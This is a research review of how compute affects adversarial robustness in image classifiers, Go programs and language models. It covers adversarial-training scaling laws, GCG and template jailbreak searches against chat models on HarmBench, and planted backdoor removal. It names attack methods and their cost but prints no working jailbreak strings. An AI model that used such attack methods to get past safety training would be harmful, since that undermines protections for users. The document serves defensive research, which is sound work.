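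For a fixed budget, only cheaper chips and more efficient training methods would help. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Efficiency gains are harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts them at threefold a year for language models, with a range of two to six, while Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Neither estimate comes from adversarial training, where the closest thing to a measurement is that Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous year's record with 20% less compute. That is a gain of 1.25 times in about a year, though a single comparison can't establish a trend.

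The table shows how many years each combination would take to make 10^30 operations of today's training affordable, with spending held constant.

| Yearly improvement | On the budget of the record CIFAR-10 run | On the budget of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 51 years | 19 years |
| Cheaper chips, methods 1.25 times as efficient | 33 years | 12 years |
| Cheaper chips, methods 3 times as efficient | 14 years | 5 years |
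| Cheaper chips, methods 6 times as efficient | 9 years | 3½ years |

The forecast depends more on the choice of efficiency figure than on anything known about chips. On the budget of the record CIFAR-10 run, changing that figure can move the forecast date from the 2030s to the 2050s. Applying the language-model figures to adversarial training is a guess. Some improvements, such as better network designs and lower-precision arithmetic, should carry over. Others concern text selection or the later stages of chatbot training and have no obvious use here.

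These dates also assume perfect training images, which no generator can yet make.

Better methods could also help by raising the ceiling. If the ceiling rose by one percentage point and the rest of the main formula stayed the same, the compute needed for 88% would fall by a factor of about 45. That is equivalent to about two and a half years of progress at the table's middle rate, which assumes that chips get cheaper and methods become three times as efficient each year.

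## Do larger images and other tasks show the same trend?

On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger and more varied photographs, robust accuracy also rises with model size, data and compute, and it shows no sign of levelling off in the largest runs. Nobody appears to have fitted a full scaling law for ImageNet, so there is no equivalent of the 10^30 estimate. The trend may not hold for other tasks. In the board game Go, programs far stronger than any human still lose to opponents trained with a small fraction of their compute.

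### Deeper networks and better recipes

The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used it to test whether adversarial training benefits from deeper networks. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers against a 30-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The attack was targeted: it picked one of the 1,000 classes at random and pushed the network towards that answer. For the final test, they ran the same kind of attack for 2,000 steps.

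| Layers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Quadrupling the depth, which roughly quadrupled the compute, added 4.5 points. In ordinary training, by contrast, adding layers beyond about 200 made little difference.

How the network was trained mattered more than its depth. A 152-layer network trained on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images scored 20.9%, while one trained on attacked images alone scored 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images and works badly when the batch mixes the two kinds. Ten-step PGD, a weaker test, would have hidden the problem, because the network trained on the mixture scored higher under it, 56.2% to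 52.5%.

Most later work limits the attacker to 4/255 but counts any wrong answer as a successful attack. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes this as harder to defend against than Xie and Yuille's targeted attack, despite the smaller limit. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in this setting, using AutoAttack as the test. They replaced the first layer of each, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutional layers, then improved the training recipe one step at a time.

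| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt, 29 million parameters | Vision transformer, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passes through the data, random starting weights | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained classifier | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavier distortion and mixing of training images | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

For ConvNeXt, the first two changes added ten points without extra adversarial training, while the last added two points and took six times as much adversarial training. Larger networks were a better use of compute than longer training. Accuracy after 50 passes over the images rose from 47.5% to 52.4% with 50 million parameters and to 54.4% with 89 million. Training the largest network for 250 passes instead of 50 added less than two points. On CIFAR-10, extra passes over the same images also soon stop helping.

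Model size alone predicts robustness poorly, though. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested public ImageNet models on the same 1,000 photographs. Two networks with the same design and 88 million parameters each scored 38.8% and 53.1% under AutoAttack, and a ConvNeXt one-third their size scored 50.1%.

How much a design change helps under one threat model also doesn't show how much it will help under another. In Singh and colleagues' basic recipe, the new first layers raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by only half a percentage point when attacks were limited in how much they could alter each pixel. When attacks were instead limited in how much they could alter the image overall, which the network had not trained against, the new layers raised accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2%.

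### Training on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, scaled up much further, to networks of up to a billion parameters and a dataset of about 1.3 billion web images. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the researchers trained each network to match an attacked image to its caption, using a separate, fixed text model.

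To reduce the compute required, they did nearly all of the training on shrunken images with only one or two attack steps. A short final stage used full-size images and three steps. In a test on a small vision transformer, that final stage raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using full-size images throughout took about four times the compute and gave 54.5%.

The table shows how accuracy under 20-step PGD changed with larger networks, larger datasets and longer training. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers with about 90, 300 and 630 million parameters. The perturbation limit was 4/255. The operation counts are the researchers' own.

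| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Images processed | Operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 0.3 billion | 5 × 10^18 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 0.3 billion | 1.7 × 10^19 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 0.3 billion | 5.7 × 10^19 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 0.3 billion | 1.7 × 10^19 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 3.4 × 10^19 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 8.1 × 10^19 | 60.5% |
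| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.6 billion | 8.8 × 10^19 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.2 billion | 3.9 × 10^20 | 68.2% |

Larger networks needed more data to make full use of their compute. On the original 1.28 million images, ViT-H used more than three times the compute of ViT-L and gained 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the larger network gained 2.2 points. The CIFAR-10 formula of Bartoldson and colleagues likewise favours increasing network size and data together.

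From the first row to the last, 77 times the compute added 15.7 points, about eight points per tenfold increase. Over a similar range of compute, the CIFAR-10 formula gives about four points per tenfold increase, even with perfect images. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet runs also differ in image size and number of attack steps, but the ImageNet trend is at least as steep.

The largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of 59.6% by a network trained with a twelfth of the compute. Wang, Li and colleagues report that their record run took 6.3 × 10^20 operations, and estimate that it would have taken about 20 times as many without their shortcuts. Their totals match a count that leaves out backward passes and treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Counting operations the same way as for the CIFAR-10 figures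 would give about 3 × 10^21, roughly twice the compute of the CIFAR-10 record.

In one of their comparisons, a forecaster who chose the design from small runs would have extrapolated the wrong curve. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt beat a vision transformer by 54.2% to 52.5%, but with LAION-400M and larger versions of both, the transformer won by 62.2% to 58.5%. Something similar happened on CIFAR-10, where WideResNets held the records until Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on generated images.

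### Is there a scaling law for ImageNet?

More recent work continues in the same direction. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with generated images and larger models. They also had to address a loss that oscillated during training and led to overfitting. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then to LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Its largest CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B for about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

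These results don't give a law that relates robust accuracy on ImageNet to model size, data and training compute together. Caballero and colleagues' ImageNet curve uses model size alone. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* considers both data and model size. It tests 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and reports that robustness improves with the logarithm of both. But its tests use random noise, masks, corruptions, changes of style and altered objects. These are much weaker than PGD or AutoAttack, which search for the change that fools a particular network, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy under those attacks.

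Wang, Li and colleagues' eight runs are too few to fit a formula like the main CIFAR-10 one, which has seven constants, and they varied several things at once. A useful fit would need a grid of network and dataset sizes with the rest of the recipe held fixed, which would take a lot of compute at this image size.

### Why ImageNet and CIFAR-10 need separate curves

The records on the two benchmarks look alike, at about 72% on ImageNet and 74% on CIFAR-10, but this is a coincidence. The usual limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half the limit on CIFAR-10, and accuracy depends heavily on it. Singh and colleagues tested one ConvNeXt, trained for 4/255, at several limits:

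| Limit on each pixel value | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

The benchmarks would not be comparable even at the same limit. Singh and colleagues further trained a ConvNeXt of this design at 8/255, and it scored 33.2% on ImageNet. After they adapted the model to CIFAR-10, it scored 58.2% at the same limit. ImageNet is harder because it has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, while CIFAR-10 has ten.

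An ImageNet photograph gives an attacker 49 times as many values to change, but it also contains more detail for the network to use. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels on a side, accuracy at 4/255 rose by 1.2 points. At 8/255, enlarging them to 320 pixels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so no single conversion factor for image size could account for both results.

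The CIFAR-10 target of 90% makes little sense on ImageNet for now. Even the billion-parameter network labels only 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, and its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, the attacker is an opponent who may play any legal move. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others showed in 2023 that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, loses to an opponent so weak that amateurs can beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is, and the opponent captures it.

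Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against such attacks. For each defence, they trained new adversaries through repeated play against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network but not see its parameters.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started at most a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions that show the ring attack. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks.

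All three failed. The table gives training compute in days on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip. The adversaries' figures include the compute used to train the earlier adversaries they started from. The search column gives the number of steps of lookahead the defended program used for each move. 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Defender's training | Adversary's training | Search | Adversary's win rate |
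|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 21,681 | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | 33,482 | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | 41,511 | 3,671 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 28,296 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | 28,296 | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

An attacker who spent as much compute as the defender could train an equally strong program and win half the games. The adversaries trained against KataGo won more than half, or nearly half, with 5% to 26% of the defender's compute. The transformer is only an apparent exception, because 2,223 of its adversary's 2,632 GPU-days had gone into the original attack, and adapting that attack to the new program took only about 400.

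The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The arms race also weakened KataGo's normal play, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the final defended version in 66% of games.

Nearly all the successful attacks were variants of the same ring. The exception was a new trick that worked against the December 2023 version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot legally recapture. People find the ring variants almost equally difficult, and an amateur can defend against them almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring first. Each defended version of KataGo learned to beat the variants it had seen, but not the next one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes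 a hybrid of convolutional and transformer blocks that is more robust than a purely convolutional network of similar size but, according to Tseng and colleagues, is still vulnerable.

### Does capability bring robustness?

KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level and still loses to adversarial opponents, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain its vulnerability. Gleave and colleagues had used adversarial opponents to beat simulated wrestlers and similar agents in 2020, but those agents were below human level and may have lost because they weren't good enough. Go should also be relatively easy to defend, because an attacker has few legal moves to choose from and the program trains by playing against an opponent.

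The likely reason for the failure is that a Go rating measures average performance against opponents who play sensibly. KataGo learns mostly from games against itself, and two copies of the same program rarely produce the positions an attacker looks for. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer, and they consider self-play training the most likely remaining cause. More self-play can raise a program's average performance without improving its worst case.

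Image classifiers show a similar gap. When Xie and Yuille took a network trained on unaltered images and retuned its normalisation layers on attacked ones, it still scored 0% under their attack. A network trained on attacked images reached 73% on unaltered ones after its normalisation layers were retuned on unaltered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) likewise found that models that handle images and text do not necessarily perform better under attack when they perform better on ordinary inputs.

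There is still some support for the idea that greater capability brings robustness. A perfect Go player could not be tricked out of a won game, so enough capability must eventually bring robustness in Go, though nobody knows how much is enough. Capability also helps adversarial training. Singh and colleagues gained between 4.5 and 10 points by starting from an ordinary classifier, although starting from a stronger one, trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, added nothing further. In Wang, Li and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% on unaltered images and from 52.5% to 68.2% under PGD. All of those runs used adversarial training, however, so we cannot tell from them what capability would have done without it.

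The evidence better supports the narrower claim that capability makes adversarial training more effective but does not replace it. Tseng and colleagues did not measure how robustness changes with KataGo's strength when everything else is held fixed. They think a full defence may be possible, because training against any known attack took little compute. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to withstand them. A compute forecast for Go would therefore depend mostly on how many different attacks the defender has to find, and nobody has estimated that number.

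## How much compute does it take to defend a language model?

Adversarial training can protect a small text classifier against one kind of attack with less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. For a spam filter, the case researchers have measured most closely, the compute needed for defence grows more slowly than the size of the model. However, an attacker needs far less compute to attack one message than the defender needs to train the filter. No one seems to have measured how the compute needed for defence grows for a chatbot.

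### The models, tasks and attacks

Most of the evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who built the spam classifiers described earlier. They used two families of public language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between the models should mostly reflect size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, but its developers have not released the training data, and the smallest model was probably trained on more text than the others.

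To make classifiers, the researchers replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two answers, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The table lists the six tasks and, for each, the lowest accuracy in repeated runs before any attack.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
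|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot replies is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |

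A seventh task tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the answers. It covers a narrower range of model sizes because only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused over 90% of the requests before an attack. The researchers attacked these models but did not adversarially train them, so all their figures for the compute needed for defence come from classifiers.

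The attacks are automated searches for a short string that makes the model fail when added to the text. Besides GCG, the researchers used random strings and BEAST, which builds a string piece by piece without gradients. Each step of a search takes a known number of passes through the model, so its compute can be counted in operations.

### Does a larger model resist attacks without a defence?

Larger models are sometimes harder to attack. When Howe and colleagues ran ten steps of GCG against the film-review classifiers, the attack success rate was almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model and under 20% for the largest. But a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam.

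Some of this is noise from pretraining. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024), an early report on the project, compared copies of the same model saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining. The choice of copy could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. A comparison between two sizes is therefore weak evidence unless the gap is large.

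On the refusal task, larger models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already gone through safety training, since the results resemble those for classifiers after a few rounds of adversarial training.

The effect of the attacker's compute is much more regular. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* the compute spent on the search, the results roughly follow

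$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model. The left-hand side is the odds of success. With *a* = 0.5, for example, a hundred times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%. The formula has no ceiling below 100%. If it holds, a defence can raise the price of an attack but cannot rule one out. Larger models often have a smaller *a*, so the attacker gains less from each increase in compute, but this varies with the task and the attack.

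### What adversarial training achieves

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some unaltered. Once the pool was large enough, they drew 800 of the 1,000 from it, favoring recent attacks and those that still fooled the model. They also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 steps of GCG to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

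On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more training, models of every size got below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers typically lose accuracy when they become robust.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more operations because each example takes more compute to attack and to learn from. The researchers call them more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. If people have to find the attacks by hand, examples are expensive and a larger model may be cheaper to defend, but if a program finds them, the number of operations matters more.

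In the early report, Howe and colleagues saw small models level off at lower robustness than large ones after 30 rounds. They warned that the small models might catch up with more training, since each of their rounds takes less compute. In the later runs, the small models trained for up to 60 rounds, and the larger models kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

### Which unseen attacks does the defence cover?

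A defender rarely knows what attack is coming, so Howe and colleagues also tested the models on attacks that differed from the ones in training.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carries over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Robustness carries over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models improve from above 95% attack success to below 75%; large models gain less |
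| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness; small ones improve slowly or stop improving |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | Robustness does not carry over reliably at any size |

Training against a strong search thus protects against a weaker one, but not the other way round. The most worrying result is in the last row: moving the string from the end of the text to the start takes an attacker no ingenuity, yet it defeats most of the defence. The researchers ran that test only once per model because it takes much more compute, but no model size did well. The models seem to have learned to guard against odd text in a particular place, with the larger ones learning a somewhat more general defence.

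Trends from small experiments can mislead, as the results for random strings show. In the early report, which covered models up to about a billion parameters, Howe and colleagues found that only the larger models gained protection against GCG from training on random strings. In the later study the small models gained more, so extrapolating the first result would have given the wrong direction. The early tests used a weaker version of GCG, which may explain part of the reversal.

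### The balance between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues saved copies of each model during adversarial training and worked out how much search it took to reach a 2% success rate against each copy. They plotted the attacker's compute per message against the defender's total compute so far, which includes the search for training examples. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope *s* corresponds to

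$$A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

where *A* is the attacker's compute, *D* the defender's, and *k* a constant for each model size. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to spend twice as much as before. Below 1, it forces the attacker to spend less than twice as much, so an attacker who also doubles gets a success rate above 2%.

All the slopes were below 1, though the paper does not list their values. How far below 1 they are matters a good deal. If the slope is 0.8, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 1.74, and the defender must use 2.4 times as much compute to double what the attacker needs. If the slope is 0.5, those figures are 1.41 and 4. The researchers report that the slopes are even less favourable to the defender when the attacker uses a search that the model did not train against.

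In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project's earlier results, Gleave (2024) said that attack and defence compute rise in proportion, which would mean a slope of about 1. He still called the balance "very offense dominated" because the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. In Howe and colleagues' published graph for GCG on Spam, defence compute ranges from roughly 10^-4 to 10^-2 of pretraining compute, while the compute used to attack one message ranges from roughly 10^-8 to 10^-6, so the defender uses around ten thousand times as much.

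That comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who spends compute once, while the attacker spends it on every message. At a 2% success rate, the attacker also has to work on an average of 50 messages to get one through. If attacking one message takes a ten-thousandth of the defender's compute, attacking 10,000 messages takes as much compute as the whole defence and gets about 200 through. That might be tolerable for a spam filter, but not for a model that could do serious harm if it failed once.

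More hopefully, the curves on the graph move up and to the left as models get larger. When the same share of pretraining compute goes to defence, the attacker of a larger model has to run the search for more steps. The graph shows attack and defence compute as shares of the model's pretraining compute, and dividing both by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so the shift reflects a real change in the balance between them. Howe and colleagues argue that if the curves kept moving this way, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

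That is a long extrapolation. The graph covers nine models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, and all of them are far on the attacker's side. More training of the same model does not help the defender catch up. Dividing the formula above by *D* gives *A/D* = *kD*^(*s*−1), which falls as *D* grows whenever *s* is below 1. Any long-run advantage for the defender would have to come from raising *k* with larger models or better methods.

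GCG is an inefficient way to find examples for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a model's internal activations instead of its input text could save compute and might change the slopes. Developers can also combine adversarial training with other defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs, or let a model reason for longer before it answers.

### How the cost of defence grows with model size

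The graph shows that defence gets relatively easier as models grow, but not how quickly. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, Jeremy Canale measured the rate using the project's public data. He preregistered the analysis by publishing the method, the code and the rule for interpreting the results before he looked at any of them.

For each model, Canale added up the defender's compute until GCG, with 128 steps of search, succeeded on at most 10% of the test emails. The success rate had to remain that low at the next saved copy of the model, and accuracy on unaltered emails had to stay within two points of where it started. He used eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs of each. All 16 runs reached the target. The fitted law is

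$$D = c\,N^{0.60}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. The power, 0.60, is the defence-cost exponent, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to defend, or between 2.6 and 6 times across that interval.

Canale concludes that scale helps, while Howe and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that larger models are less compute-efficient. Both are right, because they compare the cost with different things. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per parameter. With Canale's approximate shares, the two ends of the range look like this:

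| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.4 × 10^19 operations | 4.7 × 10^21 operations |
| Share needed for defence | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Defence | 4 × 10^16 operations | 1.4 × 10^18 operations |

The larger model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smaller one and took about 340 times as many operations to pretrain. Defending it takes about 33 times as many operations, which is why Howe and colleagues call it less compute-efficient. But as a fraction of pretraining compute, defence compute falls to about a tenth of its value for the smaller model. If defence compute grows as a power of pretraining compute, any exponent between 0 and 1 makes the amount rise and the fraction fall.

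The number of training examples needed falls as *N* to the power −0.42, so the larger model needs about a twelfth as many. Each example takes about 340 times as much compute, so total compute rises by a factor of 340/12, or a little under 30, close to the 33-fold increase in the table.

Defending these language models takes far less compute than defending image classifiers. The record CIFAR-10 model took 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train and still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. The gap probably reflects the threat models more than any difference between text and images. The language-model attacker can add only ten tokens, always in the same place, while an image attacker can change every pixel. The language models also start from a compute-intensive pretraining run that isn't counted as part of the defence.

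### How firm is the exponent?

Canale checked the fit by leaving out the largest model and predicting its compute requirement from the others. Both of its runs fell within the 95% prediction range. This does test extrapolation, but only over a doubling in size from the next largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Leaving out each size in turn gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66.

Changing the definition of success made somewhat more difference. The exponent was 0.58 with a target of 5% attack success instead of 10%, and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Testing with 32 or 64 steps of search gave 0.50. Leaving out the parameters that only translate tokens into the model's internal representation gave 0.45. Every variant stayed below 1, the value at which defence compute would grow in proportion to pretraining compute.

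Despite those numbers, the result only narrowly met Canale's rule, which required the whole interval, widened to allow for eight separate analyses, to lie below 0.9. The widened interval was 0.30 to 0.89. With just one of the two sets of runs, the result would have been undetermined.

The other tasks in the reanalysis gave lower exponents:

| Task | Defence-cost exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
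| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 |

Canale classed WordLength as undetermined because its widened interval reached 0.93. The other three passed. Language models clearly have no single exponent, even within one family and against one attack.

A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five. The attack's search grew from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, regardless of the number of rounds. By the fifth round, a small model was training against about 13 steps of search and the largest against 64. The small models therefore spent many rounds on attacks much weaker than the 128-step test, which probably inflated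 the estimate of the compute needed to defend them. If so, the true exponent is higher than 0.60.

The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their exponent is 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether the changing recipe mattered. Finding out would take new training runs with the same recipe for every model size.

Howe and colleagues disclosed that their code sometimes undercounted the compute used in attacks when an evaluation ran on several chips. The error affected only the model with 11.6 billion parameters, and they corrected the figures. It does not affect Canale's fit, which stops at 2.6 billion parameters, or the graph of attack against defence, whose nine models do not include the larger one. A second error shifted the curves of the two smallest models in a plot for training on random strings. It does not affect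 Canale's exponent for Spam, which comes from training on GCG.

For random strings there is no exponent to affect, because no model trained on them reached the 10% target. GCG's lowest success rates against these models were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. The compute needed to reach the target by training on random strings could be very large or infinite, and the data don't show which.

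Canale found that knowing the attack also mattered in a separate experiment with planted backdoors, which are hidden phrases that make a model misbehave. When the training examples included the phrase, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size tested. When the examples left it out, four of the five models still misbehaved after 4,096 examples. A backdoor is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, but in both cases defence took little training only once the defender knew what to train against.

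### What the exponent implies for larger models

If the law holds, a spam filter with a trillion parameters would need about 5 × 10^19 operations to reach the same target, or between 2 × 10^19 and 1.5 × 10^20 across the 95% interval for the exponent. That is about a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so compute would not be an obstacle for this one attack and task.

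The forecast could easily be too low. Canale proves that if the compute needed is the sum of parts that grow at different rates, a fit to small models underestimates the compute for large ones, because the fastest-growing part comes to dominate the total. Suppose that at 2.6 billion parameters two thirds of the compute grows with exponent 0.4 and one third with exponent 1. The combined exponent there is 0.6, the same as in the fit, but at a trillion parameters the compute would be nearly four times what the fitted law predicts. The spam data show a possible bend of this kind, but it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Even if the forecast were too low by a factor of four, the compute needed would still be small.

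The exponent also gives a rough idea of how much larger models must become before the defender gains the long-run advantage that Howe and colleagues argue for. With the number of search steps fixed at 128, the attacker's compute per message grows in proportion to *N* and the defender's compute grows as *N*^0.60, so the ratio of attack to defence compute grows as *N*^0.40. At that rate, closing even a thousandfold gap would require a model about 30 million times larger. The 95% interval for the exponent gives a range of about 150,000 to 4 × 10^13 times larger. The calculation is rough because the two analyses use different success rates, but it suggests that increasing model size alone will not make attacking a single message take more compute than training the defence.

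### Scoring models by the attacker's compute

A defender may not need to use more compute than the attacker, as long as the attack takes more effort than it is worth. Security engineers already rate systems by the effort it takes to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. It counts the computational operations an attacker has used by the time half the harmful requests in a benchmark have succeeded, instead of reporting the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts.

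The comparison covers three kinds of automated search on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. The first, GCG, uses the most compute per step. In the second, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and the third draws on a fixed set of templates. The compute count includes the target model, the attacker's model if there is one, and a judge that checks each answer. The table shows the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded.

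| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, pretrained only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

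From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed for an attack rises 20-fold with GCG but only 2.8-fold with the templates. An attacker who can choose will use the attack that needs less compute, so the 2.8-fold rise is the better guide to how much model size adds.

Even the 20-fold rise overstates the gain in resistance, because larger models take more compute to run. The largest of these models has 14 times the parameters of the smallest, so each step of the search can take up to 14 times as much compute. That leaves a factor of perhaps 1.5 for the extra steps the attacker needs, or somewhat more after subtracting the judge's fixed share of the compute. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the attacker's compute by the model's pretraining compute.

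The absolute numbers are also small. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at top speed, so the largest entry in the table, 521 trillion, would take it about half a second. "Not reached" only means that the attack had not succeeded on half the requests within ten attempts, while the classifiers in the earlier experiments were attacked with up to 128 steps of search.

More training does not always make a model more robust, as the rows for Tulu 3 show. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, made it much harder to attack. The two later stages undid part of that gain, and by the end the templates needed only half as much compute as before. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. Rewriting and template attacks needed more compute against this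 version, but GCG reached 50% with 189 trillion operations, which it had not done against the ordinary version. Within a single model, the compute needed varied up to fivefold between categories of harmful request, so an attacker targeting the easiest category would need less than these averages suggest.

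## Can compute spent when the model answers replace compute spent in training?

Compute spent when the model answers can only partly replace compute spent in training. Language models that reason for longer before answering are harder to mislead on tasks with clear rules, even without adversarial training. Longer reasoning helps much less when the rules are ambiguous, and on adversarially altered images it seems to help only if the model is already fairly robust. Separate filters can stop many attacks on language models with as little as 1% more compute per answer, but they cover only the subjects they were trained on.

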